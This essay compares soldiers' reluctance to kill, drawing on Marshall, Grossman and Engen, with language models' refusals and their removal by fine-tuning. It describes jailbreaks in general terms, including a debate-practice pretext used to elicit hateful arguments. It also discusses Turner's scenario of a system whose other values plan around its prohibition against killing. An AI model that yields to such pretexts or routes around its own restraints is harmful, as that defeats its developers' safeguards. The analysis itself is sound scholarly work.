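# Overriding the reluctance to harm in soldiers and in language models

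## Soldiers who did not fire and models that refuse

A harm-avoidance disposition is a tendency, in a person or a machine, not to harm others or help harm them. Most people appear to have one, at least when it comes to killing. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train a comparable tendency into them, so a model that will explain any recipe will refuse to help poison someone.

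Some people want to override these dispositions. Armies need infantrymen who shoot, and according to a popular account of American military training, the US Army learned how to produce them after 1945. Anyone with the right access to a language model can train it a little further, and after some kinds of further training it answers requests it used to refuse. Here, "override" means any change, in a soldier or a model, after which the disposition no longer shows in behaviour, whether or not the disposition still exists.

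### Marshall's ratio of fire

S. L. A. Marshall was an American journalist who served as a field historian with the US Army in the Second World War. He interviewed enlisted men in groups, gathering those who had survived an action as soon as he could afterward and having them piece together what each had seen and done. Chambers (2003), in *S. L. A. Marshall's Men Against Fire*, recounts that at Makin Island in the Pacific, in November 1943, Marshall could question survivors of a night counterattack the next day, but after the Normandy landings he had to wait several weeks.

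The best-known claim in Marshall's *Men Against Fire* (1947) concerns the ratio of fire, the share of soldiers in a unit who fire their weapons in an engagement. Marshall wrote that about 15 percent fired on an average day. According to the passage that Spiller (1988) quotes, the figure rarely rose above 25 percent, even in the most aggressive companies under the heaviest pressure.

Many historians now think Marshall guessed this figure or made it up. Chambers interviewed an officer who had escorted Marshall to several group interviews in Korea, and concluded that the number "was probably a guess". In a 2002 article on HistoryNet, the military analyst Russell Glenn writes that there is convincing evidence Marshall fabricated it.

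Marshall's claim is stronger than it may sound. *Volume of Fire as an Effective Measurement of Infantry Performance in Battle*, a US Army monograph (Crenshaw, 1986), quotes him more fully. He counted every man who fired at enemy positions or personnel at any time during an entire engagement, with anything from a carbine to a machine gun, so a single shot was enough. Most men with heavier weapons, such as flamethrowers and bazookas, did use them, so the majority who did not fire were ordinary riflemen. In Glenn's summary of the claim, it made no difference how many months of combat the men had seen, or even whether the enemy was about to overrun them.

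Marshall attributed soldiers' failure to fire to their upbringing. He wrote that the American soldier comes from a civilisation that forbids killing, and that he has absorbed the prohibition "practically with his mother's milk". It holds back his trigger finger although he is hardly aware of it.

Chambers thinks Marshall's number was a guess, but still credits it with helping to change Army infantry training to raise rates of fire. Glenn adds that sergeants and officers who went to Vietnam early in the American build-up worried, largely because of Marshall, that their men would not shoot.

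Marshall reported that the problem shrank and then more or less disappeared. He spent the winter of 1950–51 in Korea for the Operations Research Office, which did studies for the Army at Johns Hopkins University. In his report on the trip, *Commentary on Infantry Operations and Weapons Usage in Korea*, he found "a remarkably high average of individual participation with weapons". Chambers gives his conclusion as more than half of the infantrymen, and Crenshaw gives it as approximately 50 percent. The Office's director warned in the foreword that the work was "not statistical". Marshall attributed the rise partly to sergeants and corporals supervising the fire along the line, a different sort of cause from a change in the men themselves.

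The figures for Vietnam come from *Vietnam Primer*, a pamphlet the Army issued after Marshall and a serving officer, David Hackworth, spent 90 days there from December 1966. Marshall and Hackworth drew on group interviews with more than a hundred rifle companies. They wrote that in a company that fought for several hours, at least 80 percent of the men fired, and the only ones who did not were administrative troops at the rear and some of the badly wounded. On patrols in brief, heavy contact, they wrote, the rate was "not infrequently 100 percent".

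### Grossman's reading

The figures are well known today largely because of Dave Grossman, a US Army lieutenant colonel whose book *On Killing* appeared in the mid-1990s and was included on the US Marine Corps' recommended reading list. Grossman interpreted the numbers from the three wars as showing that soldiers had a resistance to killing and that it was overcome. People usually quote his percentages, which differ slightly from Marshall's. The right-hand column below follows Mann's (1996) review of *On Killing*.

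| War | Marshall's own figure | Grossman's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Second World War | about 15 percent on an average day, rarely above 25 | 15 to 20 percent |
| Korea | about half, or somewhat more | 55 percent |
| Vietnam | 80 percent or more in rifle companies, not infrequently 100 on patrols | 90 to 95 percent |

Marshall blamed the resistance on upbringing, but Grossman held that it is inborn, or "powerful" and "innate" in the words of Publishers Weekly's review. He based part of his case on animals. According to Mann, he argued that when two members of a species threaten each other, they mostly posture, and if posturing fails one of them fights, flees or submits, but the contest almost never ends in a death. He thought people behave in much the same way, and gave the example of his grandfather, who served on a firing squad in the First World War and boasted that he had always aimed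 to miss. He also held that the resistance weakens with distance, so it is strongest at arm's length and weaker for a man who throws a grenade and need not see or hear the result.

If a reluctance that strong kept most riflemen from firing in 1944, and nearly all riflemen fired in 1966, something must have overcome it. Grossman argued that training did, and he named three methods, which the martial arts journal EJMAS quotes from his book as "desensitization, conditioning, and denial defense mechanisms".

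Desensitisation means dulling a reaction by repeated exposure. Mann cites a description of the Marine training camp at Parris Island during the Vietnam War, where much of the talk was about the joys of killing. The recruits recognised this talk as bluster and enjoyed it as such, but according to the description it still helped harden them to the enemy's suffering.

Conditioning changes behaviour by repeatedly pairing events or by reward and punishment. In classical conditioning, an animal learns to associate one event with another. Pavlov's dogs had often heard a sound just before food arrived, and they came to salivate at the sound alone. In operant conditioning, the result of an act makes the act more or less frequent, as when a rat presses a lever again because it brought food last time. Grossman thought that modern armies use both, and his clearest example of operant conditioning is the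 rifle range. Recruits used to take slow aim at a bullseye. On the newer ranges, a man-shaped target pops up, the recruit fires, and if he hits it the target falls at once, which is his reward. After enough repetitions, he fires almost by reflex.

Grossman preferred drill to argument because, according to the US Office of Justice Programs' abstract of his book, he believed that frightened or angry people stop thinking with the forebrain and fall back on the midbrain, which learns only by conditioning. The neuroscience is rough, but it implies that what a soldier believes about killing matters less, in the moment, than what he has practised.

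The remaining method, denial, comes from the same practice. A soldier who has shot at hundreds of silhouettes can partly convince himself in combat that he is shooting at another silhouette.

Grossman argues that the conditioning drastically increased stress after combat, according to a summary by his publisher, Hachette Book Group. Mann writes that, in Grossman's view, killing in battle is usually reflexive and the psyche responds later.

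### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. To write a reply, the program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Large models have many billions of them.

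The model's weights start out random, so its predictions are useless. The developer then runs the model over a very large amount of text from books, websites and computer code. At each position, the model gives a probability *p* to the word that actually comes next, and the training program computes a penalty of −log *p*. If the text is "the cat sat on the mat", the penalty for "mat" is about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01, and about 0.7 if the model gave it 0.5. The program then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and continues through the text.

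After a great many such nudges, the developer has a base model, a language model that has learned to predict text but has not yet been trained as an assistant. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add five more questions, because lists of questions are common in documents. Its responses to harmful requests are also inconsistent. Its training text includes both people who refuse requests and people who comply, so whether it refuses depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles.

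Next, developers train the model to act as an assistant. They collect sample conversations in which an assistant answers the way they would like, and train the model to predict those, with the same penalty as before. Usually they also have the model write several answers to one request, have people or another model grade them, and adjust the weights to make the better-graded kinds more probable. Engineers call the grade a reward. The method resembles operant conditioning because reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science it belongs to, took some of its early ideas from the psychology of animal learning.

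Refusal training applies these methods to harmful requests. The sample conversations pair these requests with refusals, and graders give lower ratings to answers that help. Developers also include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen program, because a model that refuses those is annoying to use. In practice, developers mix refusal training with the rest of assistant training, so the stages are less separate than a step-by-step account suggests. Many companies also run a separate filter that blocks some requests before they reach the model. The model's own tendency to refuse is stored in its weights, along with everything else it learned in training.

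### What it means that a model stops refusing

Once the developer stops training a model, talking to it does not change its weights. A user can sometimes get past a refusal with an oddly worded request, known as a jailbreak, but the next user gets the same model with the same refusals.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training the finished model further on a small, chosen set of examples. (Engineers also use the word for assistant training, but here it means only training done after that.) Most fine-tuning is unremarkable. A hospital might fine-tune a model on a few thousand of its own discharge letters so that new ones follow the house style. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune those. Others keep the weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples.

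Suppose someone asks a model for a cruel rhyme about a colleague's stammer, to pin up in the office kitchen. The model replies that it won't write something to humiliate a colleague, and offers a friendly rhyme instead. After someone fine-tunes the model, the identical request produces four lines of mockery.

A model that used to refuse a request for an unkind rhyme and now complies may have changed very little. The most likely continuation of the request used to be the opening words of a refusal, and now it is the opening words of a rhyme. The model did not have to learn to rhyme or to be unkind in verse, because its original training text contained many examples of both. Similarly, Marshall's riflemen already knew how to fire a rifle.

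In this section, a model refuses when the text it produces declines a request. Researchers can measure this without settling whether anything inside the model resembles what a soldier feels with his finger on the trigger. They give a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the share it declines, then fine-tune the model and repeat the test with the same list. This refusal rate is the closest equivalent to the ratio of fire, though it counts refusals, whereas the ratio of fire counts the soldiers who fired. The evidence behind the refusal rate is much better, because researchers can keep every answer a model gives, while Marshall depended on what tired men in a bunker remembered and what he jotted down of it.

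### Three questions about both cases

Marshall traced soldiers' restraint to childhood, and Grossman traced it to human nature. Either origin would make it very deep, yet by their own figures it gave way in about twenty years. A model's refusals are trained in at a late stage, on top of a base model with no settled tendency to refuse. It is unclear whether a disposition that forms late must be shallow, and whether one that gives way was shallow all along.

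Overriding soldiers' reluctance to harm takes weeks of drill, the presence of a sergeant and perhaps pressure from comrades, while overriding a model's refusals takes training examples, computing time and money.

Persistence concerns what has happened to the disposition once it no longer shows. It may be masked, meaning that it still exists but something else keeps it from showing. It may be removed, so that someone would have to rebuild it from nothing. Or it may be gated, meaning that it is off in some situations and intact in others, as with a veteran who fired whenever he had to but would never consider hurting anyone at home. The model that wrote the rhyme and a rifleman who fired in Vietnam could each be in any of these conditions, and the rhyme or the shot alone is not enough to tell which.

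## What "deep" and "shallow" mean, and the argument from soldiers to models

The reluctance to kill is deep in the sense that it started early, whether it comes from upbringing or from birth. But people who call a model's refusals shallow most often mean that the refusals are easy to remove. A disposition can start early and still be easy to remove, so anyone arguing from soldiers to models has to specify which kind of depth they mean.

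### Five senses of depth

Depth can mean at least five things:

- Origin: the disposition is inborn, or it formed early in life or early in training.
- Breadth: it shows in a wide range of situations, including unfamiliar ones.
- Connection: it hangs together with other things the agent values, so that giving it up would mean revising those too.
- Resistance: it takes a lot of time, pressure or training to stop it from showing.
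- Persistence: after something has stopped it from showing, it still exists and may come back.

The blink reflex has a very early origin and high persistence, but little resistance. People are born with it. Someone putting in contact lenses for the first time blinks on the first few tries when his finger touches his eye, but by the end of the afternoon he can usually hold the eye open. He still has the reflex, though, and a speck of grit will make him blink as hard as ever.

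Touch-typing is nearly the opposite. A person may learn it at thirty, it works only on a keyboard, and it has nothing to do with their values. Yet if they switch to a keyboard with a different layout, they will hit the wrong keys for weeks, and they may still reach for the old positions decades later.

Breadth and connection can also vary independently. A man who was once badly ill after eating oysters may refuse them everywhere, even when it offends his host, though the refusal has no bearing on his other beliefs. A doctor's promise to one patient covers a single case, but it draws on her whole idea of what a doctor should be.

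Resistance and persistence are the easiest to confuse because both sound like toughness. A foam cushion and a lump of wet clay offer the same slight resistance to a thumb, but only the cushion regains its shape afterward.

In Grossman's account, the inborn reluctance to kill has limited breadth. He acknowledged that it weakens with distance and that ordinary people can overcome it when they are in a group, when someone in authority tells them to, or when the enemy is running away. Researchers can't tell from the late origin of a model's refusals how broad, resistant or persistent they are, so they have to find out by experiment.

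### Finks, masks and mimics

Persistence is hard to observe because the behaviour that would reveal the disposition has stopped. Philosophers have worked on a general form of this problem. A glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, so its fragility must depend on what it would do if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls the obvious definition the simple conditional analysis: an object is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C occurred. This leaves no room for masked dispositions. By this definition, a soldier who would fire on the enemy when ordered to has no disposition to hold back when ordered.

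C. B. Martin published a counterexample in 1994, an imaginary device called an electro-fink. It is attached to a dead wire, senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire, and makes the wire live just before it does. The wire would conduct if touched, so it is live by the definition, even though it is plainly dead. The device can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead whenever anything is about to touch it, so anyone who tested the wire by touching it would find it dead every time.

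Mark Johnston and Alexander Bird described a different kind of interference, which Johnston called a mask and Bird an antidote. For example, a fragile glass packed in protective material won't break if you hit it, but it is as fragile as before, because the packing only blocks the process by which the blow would break it.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, illustrate finks and masks with a fire in a fireplace, which could burn the house down if it got too hot. In one house, a heat detector sets off sprinklers that douse the fire. The sprinklers are a fink because they remove the fire's power to destroy the house just when it would otherwise have done so. In the other house, the detector drops steel plates around the fireplace. The plates are a mask, since the fire burns as fiercely as before but can't spread.

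There are also mimics, which produce the behaviour without the disposition. Handfield and Bird's example is an iron cooking pot with a grenade attached, which breaks when struck although iron pots are not fragile. Mimics can make both soldiers and models seem reluctant to harm when they aren't. A rifleman who holds his fire because he is terrified, or because he can't see anyone to shoot at, looks like one who is reluctant to kill. Similarly, a separate filter that a company runs in front of its model may block a request that the model itself would have answered.

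David Lewis tried to repair the definition in 1997. In his version, an object is disposed to do M in condition C if it has some intrinsic property B, meaning a fact about its own make-up, such that if C occurred and the object kept B for long enough, C and B together would cause it to do M. For a live wire, B might be its free electrons. This deals with the reversed electro-fink, because the wire would have conducted if it had kept the property that made it live. It doesn't obviously deal with the packed glass, which keeps its molecular structure and still doesn't break. But B is still a useful term here. It refers to whatever in the soldier's brain or the model's weights originally produced the restraint, and whether that disposition persists depends largely on what has happened to B.

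### Can the mask be inside?

The packing and the steel plates are outside the things they affect, whereas a soldier's training ends up inside the soldier and fine-tuning in the model's weights. Handfield and Bird argue that this difference matters a great deal.

Handfield and Bird compare two men. Joon is lactose intolerant because his body doesn't make lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. He mixes lactase into his milk and feels fine, but he is still lactose intolerant, and the added enzyme is an antidote. Jim's body makes its own lactase, so we would say he isn't lactose intolerant, not that his enzymes permanently mask an intolerance. Handfield and Bird conclude that a disposition is absent when the interference is part of the thing itself and lasts. They allow a possible exception for temporary interference, based on an example from Michael Fara. A man who gets stomach aches from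 lemons drinks some milk first, and lemons don't hurt him for about an hour. Fara thinks the man still has the disposition during that hour, but would lose it if a surgeon permanently altered his gut.

If that is right, lasting training can't mask a soldier's reluctance and fine-tuning can't mask a model's refusals. Both would be in Jim's position.

Other philosophers, including Randolph Clarke, accept masks inside the agent. Clarke recalled a childhood football game in which he broke free, ran for the goal and dropped the ball. He thinks he had the ability to score, but his own tendency to drop the ball masked it. Sungho Choi replied that this way of talking leads to absurdities. Because a healthy bird has weight, we would have to say that it is disposed to fall out of the sky and that its ability to fly masks this disposition. *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks* (Kittle, 2015) reviews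 the dispute and looks for a position between the two sides.

Kittle answers that dispositions vary in strength. An irascible man may lose his temper only half the time when someone provokes him. Two opposed dispositions can't both hold in nearly all the same cases, which is why the falling bird sounds absurd, but weaker ones can coexist. A boy might count as able to take the ball all the way if he managed it in 30 percent of attempts, and as prone to drop it if he did so in 20 percent. A model may be more like the boy than the bird if it answers the same harmful request on some tries and declines it on others, which can happen because it picks words by probability.

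We can also keep part of the idea of an internal mask by attributing the disposition to a part. Handfield and Bird discuss a pocket calculator with a ten-digit display. It can't show larger sums, but one might hold that its processor follows the rule for addition perfectly and the display merely gets in the way. They object that nobody has given a principled reason for picking out the processor rather than, say, the processor together with the memory. That is a fair objection to a theory of rule-following, but it matters less to someone who wants the old behaviour back, because he needs to know whether the part that used to produce it is still there and working. From here on, "masked" means that the mechanism behind the restraint survives, but something else (inside or outside) blocks its effect, and the effect would return if the block went away. "Removed" means that the mechanism no longer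 exists.

### Gated dispositions, and how to tell

Kittle gives the most useful example for "gated". A metallurgist called Ally sorts metal rods by whether they break when dropped. Her laboratory is at between 10 and 20 kelvin, close to absolute zero, and some rods shatter there. If she dropped one of these in her London kitchen, it wouldn't break. Wherever the rod is, it has the disposition to break when dropped in extreme cold and lacks the disposition to break when dropped in a London kitchen. Kittle concludes that "disposed to break when dropped" doesn't pick out a property until someone specifies the circumstances.

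The veteran who fired in battle but would never hurt anyone at home may be like that rod. Training may have made him that way, or his reluctance may always have depended on his circumstances. If it always did, the army didn't override it and only put him in circumstances where he would fire.

A related, more recent account of dispositions, by David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, allows for degrees. On their view, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of possible cases of C, and it is more disposed than another object if that proportion is higher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports critics' reply that there are infinitely many cases and no agreed way to weigh them. Refusal rates raise the same difficulty on a small scale. A model that declines 95 percent of a list of requests has been measured only on that list, and a gated model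 could do very well on it if all the prompts came from one side of the gate.

Three things a tester can do bear on which condition an agent is in. None of them works well alone.

| Condition | Try other situations | Take away the suspected interference | Teach the restraint again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked | Restraint stays absent wherever the mask is at work | Restraint returns without new teaching | Probably quick |
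| Removed | Restraint stays absent | Restraint stays absent | About as slow as the first time |
| Gated | Restraint appears in some situations | Returns everywhere if the interference made the gate | Needed only where the restraint is off |

The speed of relearning is the weakest of these signs. A fine-tuned model might have lost its tendency to refuse but kept its ability to recognise which requests are harmful. It would then relearn to refuse faster than a base model would learn to, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the tendency had survived.

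Masked and gated dispositions can also look alike from outside. Suppose a soldier fires only when his sergeant is watching. His reluctance may be masked, meaning that it is as strong as ever but the sergeant's presence outweighs it, or gated, meaning that it disappears when the sergeant appears. Only masked reluctance should produce some sign of conflict while the sergeant watches, such as hesitating or aiming high. With a model, the corresponding evidence would have to come from inside, by checking whether the processing that normally leads to a refusal starts and is then blocked, or never starts.

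### Engen's inference from ease

Robert Engen, a Canadian military historian, doubts that there is much resistance to killing. He bases part of his case against Grossman on questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers filled out during the war. He also points out that ordinary people will readily inflict what they believe is lethal pain when an authority tells them to, and that support troops behind the lines are, by some reports, more prone to atrocities than the men who do the fighting. He argues that if a resistance to killing can be undone so easily and consistently, it probably doesn't exist.

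Engen's inference relies on an unstated premise, that a resistance is hard to undo if it exists. This is false as a general rule, because how easily something gives way depends on what is applied to it. A good lock might withstand a crowbar for an hour yet open easily with the right key, and that ease doesn't show that the door was unlocked. An order from a superior may work on the reluctance to kill as the key works on the lock.

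The lock comparison helps Grossman only up to a point. A door can open to one key and still be locked, but calling it locked means little if any key, a coin or a firm push will also open it. Engen makes a similar point about Grossman's exceptions. Groups, authority and a fleeing enemy together cover much of what happens in war, and he thinks the list is long enough to put the resistance in question even by Grossman's own standards. The word "consistently" therefore matters more to Engen's argument than "easily" does. When several unrelated pressures all undo a resistance, the defence needs a separate key for each, and it becomes less believable with every one it adds.

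The inference does establish that Grossman's strongest claims can't be right. Grossman wrote that in most circumstances soldiers will die before they overcome the resistance, and he held that a small minority, about two percent, had done most face-to-face killing until recent times. But people who will do lethal harm on a stranger's instructions are capable of it. They may still be reluctant, as the man with the contact lens still has his blink reflex. Engen allows for some kind of resistance and attributes it to ethics and upbringing, which puts him closer to Marshall than his conclusion suggests. But how easily a resistance is overridden isn't evidence of where it came from either, because the blink reflex is inborn and can be overridden in an afternoon.

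The same inference is much less plausible for models. It would conclude that a model never had a real disposition to refuse if a little fine-tuning stops it from refusing. But anyone can test the model before fine-tuning and watch it decline one request after another, which is what having the disposition means on Manley and Wasserman's account. In soldiers, the override is comparatively well attested, but whether the disposition exists is disputed. It is easy to show that models have the disposition, and the open questions are how broad it is, what it is connected to and what happens to it when it is overridden.

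### Millière on conflicting norms

The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues in "Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment" that models are shallow in the sense of connection. The American Philosophical Association gave him a 2025 prize for the paper, according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers*.

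Developers train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims sometimes conflict. Many jailbreaks intensify this conflict. For instance, a user claims to be a student preparing for a debate and asks the model to argue a hateful position so he can practise against it. Refusing would then seem unhelpful, so the model may comply.

People often face such conflicts. Millière borrows W. D. Ross's distinction between obligations that carry some weight and what one ought to do after weighing everything. If you have promised to meet a friend and can prevent a serious accident on the way, the promise still counts for something, but you stop and help. An employee whose supposed colleague urgently asks for access to a restricted system can weigh her obligations in the same way, by considering what would happen if she refused and whether there is another way to help.

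Millière argues that ordinary models have no such step. Training reinforces particular responses to particular kinds of input, and when two of them conflict, the outcome depends on which one the wording of the request brings out more strongly. To the objection that models just don't understand what is going on, he answers that they can usually identify a far-fetched story if asked directly, but don't apply that knowledge where it is needed. He grants that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, resist some attacks better, but reports that DeepSeek's R1 could note a safety concern in its reasoning and then produce the harmful answer anyway. R1 dates from January 2025, and newer models may do better.

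Millière's contrast between people and models is weaker for soldiers than for office workers. He accepts that people stop deliberating under time pressure, emotional distress or a heavy mental load, and that con artists exploit this. A soldier in a firefight faces all three. If Grossman is right that frightened men fall back on what they have practised, then a rifleman under fire doesn't weigh his actions any more than the model does, and drill is partly meant to ensure this. He may still deliberate well in barracks. So people have the advantage Millière describes only in some circumstances.

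His argument also concerns jailbreaks rather than fine-tuning. A model that did weigh its norms against each other would be harder to jailbreak, but someone with access to its weights might be able to remove both this weighing and the refusals by fine-tuning.

### Turner on isolated prohibitions

In *Positive values seem more robust and lasting than prohibitions*, Alex Turner also discusses connection, but he looks at how a value develops over time. His example is a baby who learns to drink juice when it is in front of her. Later she happens to turn and see some juice nearby that had been out of view. Drinking it rewards the turn, so she learns to look around for juice. Then she learns to crawl to it. With each success she learns an earlier step, until she can make plans that involve juice along with other things she cares about, such as her friends. Turner calls a learned value of this kind,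 active in some situations and dormant in others, a shard.

Suppose developers penalise an AI system for killing people, in realistic situations, until it acquires the strong rule "if about to kill someone, don't". Turner doubts that this shard can grow the way the one for juice did. Refraining from an action doesn't lead on to anything else, so there are no earlier steps for the system to learn. The rule may get a little stronger each time it prevents an expected penalty, but it stays primitive and plays no part in the system's goals.

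Meanwhile the rule obstructs the system's other values, whatever they are. A plan to delete the rule openly might trigger it, because the system could foresee that deleting it would lead to killing. But the other values could favour plans in which the killing never becomes salient, and those plans would never trigger the rule. Turner advises teaching systems to want to protect and help people, since a want like that can extend into plans, as the desire for juice did.

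Turner presents this as guesses and intuitions and reports no experiment. People also seem to provide counterexamples. Most of us have never made a goal of not eating human flesh, yet the prohibition holds up very well. Turner could reply that it holds up because it rests on the many positive ways we value other people. But then the prohibition isn't isolated, and his worry applies to fewer human prohibitions than one might have thought.

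The manoeuvre Turner describes closely resembles one in Grossman. Grossman's soldier half believes he is shooting at another silhouette, and under that description of his act the ban on killing doesn't come up. The army supplied the description through the targets on the range, whereas Turner's system arrives at a description of its own act through its own planning. Fine-tuning needs no such description, since the person doing it can weaken a refusal from outside without relying on the model's other values.

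### The argument from analogy

With these pieces in place, the argument from soldiers to models can be written out:

1. Most people have a disposition against killing that began early and is connected to much else that they value.
2. Armies have nevertheless got most of their soldiers to shoot to kill, with training that is short compared with an upbringing.
3. In most of those soldiers the disposition persisted, masked or gated, and they came home and hurt nobody.
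4. Refusal training gives a language model a disposition that resembles the soldier's in whatever respects decide how it responds to an override.
5. So a short course of further training can override a model's refusals (from 1, 2 and 4).
6. And the disposition behind the refusals will persist in the model afterwards (from 3 and 4).

Premise 2 relies on Marshall's figures, and premise 3 needs evidence about veterans. The conclusion in 5 hardly depends on the comparison with soldiers, because researchers can fine-tune a model and count its refusals, which gives better evidence than an analogy.

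People sometimes support 5 by arguing that if a disposition as deep as the one against killing gives way, a shallow one surely will. This assumes that there is a single scale of depth, and that soldiers' reluctance is deeper on it than models'. The examples of blinking and typing show that there is no such scale, because an inborn reflex gave way in an afternoon while a habit learned at thirty persisted for weeks.

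An analogy could be more useful for 6, since persistence is harder to observe, but premise 4 is also most doubtful there. Perhaps a soldier's reluctance survives a war because it is connected to his family, his religion and his idea of what sort of man he is, all of which still depend on it when he gets home. If Millière is right that refusals have little of this kind behind them, the model may lack what preserved the soldier's disposition. Someone could therefore accept the first three premises and reasonably expect the opposite of 6.

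### Differences that remain however the evidence turns out

Anyone who holds a model's weights can change them directly, whereas an army can change a soldier's reluctance to harm only through what he sees, hears and does. The army also has to repeat the training for every recruit, while the owner of a fine-tuned model can copy the file as often as he likes.

Copying is also a great help to researchers, who can keep the original model, alter a copy in one respect and compare the two on identical requests. No historian could do this with a rifle company. But copying can mislead anyone asking whether a disposition persists after the alteration. Putting the original weights back restores the refusals, which doesn't show whether the altered copy still had the disposition.

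The soldier also knows that he is in training and roughly what it is for. He can agree, refuse to serve, or pretend to comply and aim to miss, as Grossman's grandfather did. A man who thinks carefully about a war, decides that it is just and fires for that reason has weighed one obligation against another, as Ross described. His disposition against killing may be intact but outweighed, so it is doubtful whether "override" is the right word here. Fine-tuning on fixed examples leaves no room for such a choice, because the training program moves the weights towards the examples whatever the model would have written itself. Reinforcement learning leaves a little more room, because it grades answers that the model produced.

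The soldier remembers what he did long after the training is over. Other people ask him about it or avoid the subject, and he may come to think he was right or be sorry for the rest of his life. Any of this can strengthen or weaken the disposition, so his restraint at fifty partly results from thirty years of living with what he did at twenty. A fine-tuned model's weights don't change until someone trains it again.

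## What the firing figures can show about an inhibition

Premise 2 of that argument, that armies have got most of their soldiers to shoot to kill despite a disposition against it, usually rests on Marshall's figures. The figures support the premise only if two inferences hold. The first is that the men who did not fire were held back by an inhibition, meaning a reluctance to kill strong enough to stop a man from firing. The second is that more men fired later because training overcame that inhibition. Either inference could be wrong even if the figures were sound, and the early figure is unsound.

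### How Marshall could have got his number

Roger Spiller, a historian at the US Army's staff college, looked for Marshall's data and published his findings in *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire* (Spiller, 1988). An article in American Heritage (1989) reports what he found. Marshall gave different counts of the rifle companies he had interviewed: about 400 in his book, 603 in lectures at the college, and "something over 500" by 1957. He said he needed two to four days to go over one day's fighting with a company. At two days each, 400 companies would have taken 800 days without a day off, and Marshall didn't reach Britain until late June 1944. Spiller calculated that Marshall would have finished in October or November 1946, around the time he was writing the book.

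Spiller found no evidence of counting either. Marshall mentioned no statistics in his letters, and his surviving notebooks contain no tallies. John Westover, the officer who assisted him on his travels across Europe, couldn't remember him asking soldiers about failing to fire. Spiller concluded that the systematic collection of data "appears to have been an invention". Chambers adds that Marshall claimed to have filled some 800 notebooks, most of which nobody has located.

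Frank Brennan, the escort officer whom Chambers interviewed, was a lieutenant in Korea in the spring of 1953. He remembered about half a dozen haggard men in a sandbag bunker, and Marshall asking them where they had been and what they had seen, occasionally making a note on a steno pad. Firing came up incidentally, and though Marshall sometimes asked about it directly, he didn't push the matter or ask every man. Brennan had read *Men Against Fire* in training and asked Marshall whether its percentages were supportable, and Marshall assured him that they were. When Chambers asked if that meant Marshall had tried to quantify them, Brennan was no longer sure that Marshall had given him a definite answer.

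Brennan saw two or three sessions in a different war from the one in dispute and described them almost fifty years later. By themselves, his memories are weak evidence of what Marshall did in 1944. But they agree with Westover's, and neither man saw Marshall count anything.

Westover nevertheless defended Marshall, his old chief, in a letter that American Heritage printed as *U.S. Infantrymen Under Fire*. He agreed that Marshall hadn't asked who fired, and thought Marshall was right not to, since soldiers would have answered about as accurately as schoolchildren asked whether they had brushed their teeth. He thought an estimate had to come from the stories as they unfolded. He said there were perhaps a hundred interviews in the Second World War and insisted that he and Marshall had discussed how many men fired, contrary to Spiller's report of him. He thought Marshall was wrong to put a number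 on something he couldn't quantify, but that Marshall's generalisations held "the essence of truth".

That defence is reasonable, because an experienced observer's impression is some evidence. But Westover described men who skulked, who moved only under direct orders, or who would go to the guardhouse or a psychiatric ward "rather than face fire". They were afraid of being shot, and nothing in his description suggests that they were reluctant to harm the enemy.

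Marshall had other defenders. According to History News Network's *Why Does the NYT Continue to Cite Historian S.L.A. Marshall*, his grandson said that reports by other combat historians, in an archive in El Paso, confirmed the theory. The editor of American Heritage stood by the magazine's article but conceded that Marshall "may or may not have been right". In *S.L.A. Marshall and the Ratio of Fire*, Engen (2011) found a few wartime complaints from people other than Marshall about riflemen not firing, almost all in US Army reports. Some of the same American sources also praise men for holding their fire, or criticise them for shooting too much. So firing may well have been low in some American units at some times, but nobody is known to have measured 15 percent.

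### Armies that fired too much

Canadian infantry fought the same enemy in the same theatres from 1943 to 1945, with similar equipment. History News Network's *Historian analyzes Second World War surveys* describes a long questionnaire about battle experience, designed by the British army, which Canadian captains, majors and lieutenant colonels filled in as they came out of the line in Italy and north-west Europe in 1944 and 1945. Engen read 161 of these forms. *Against A Noble Lie*, Book and Sword's review of his book on them, quotes his main finding that not one officer complained of too little fire, or of men staying out of the fighting on a large scale. Officers more often complained that their men fired too much.

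In American Heritage's *Marshall Continued*, a reader defended Marshall by saying that he had described Western citizen armies in general and never singled out Americans. That reading is fair, but it makes the Canadians a proper test of his claim.

The questionnaires have limits. The ratio of fire is the share of men who fire, but the officers were mostly commenting on the volume of fire. An officer in Normandy could hear how much his company was firing far more easily than he could see who was doing it. If twenty frightened riflemen emptied their magazines while eighty others stayed silent, the company might sound as if it fired too much. Officers also had some reason not to write down that their men wouldn't fight, even on an internal form. And their training had taught them to look for excessive fire. In a 1943 training letter that Engen quotes, General Crerar passed on the view of officers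 back from North Africa that troops always open fire too soon. An army memorandum of May 1944 urged the soldier to "wait and again wait".

Still, an officer would surely have noticed if four-fifths of his riflemen failed to fire in every fight. If that had been happening, all 161 officers must have missed it or kept quiet about it. Harold Leinbaugh, who commanded an American rifle company in Germany, made a similar point to American Heritage about six-man patrols. If each man has a 15 percent chance of firing and the men act independently, the chance that nobody fires is 0.85⁶, or about 38 percent. Men on patrol do influence each other, but if they tend to fire or hold back together, that chance is even higher. Leinbaugh asked former infantrymen, from privates to four-star generals, and none of them recalled any such failure.

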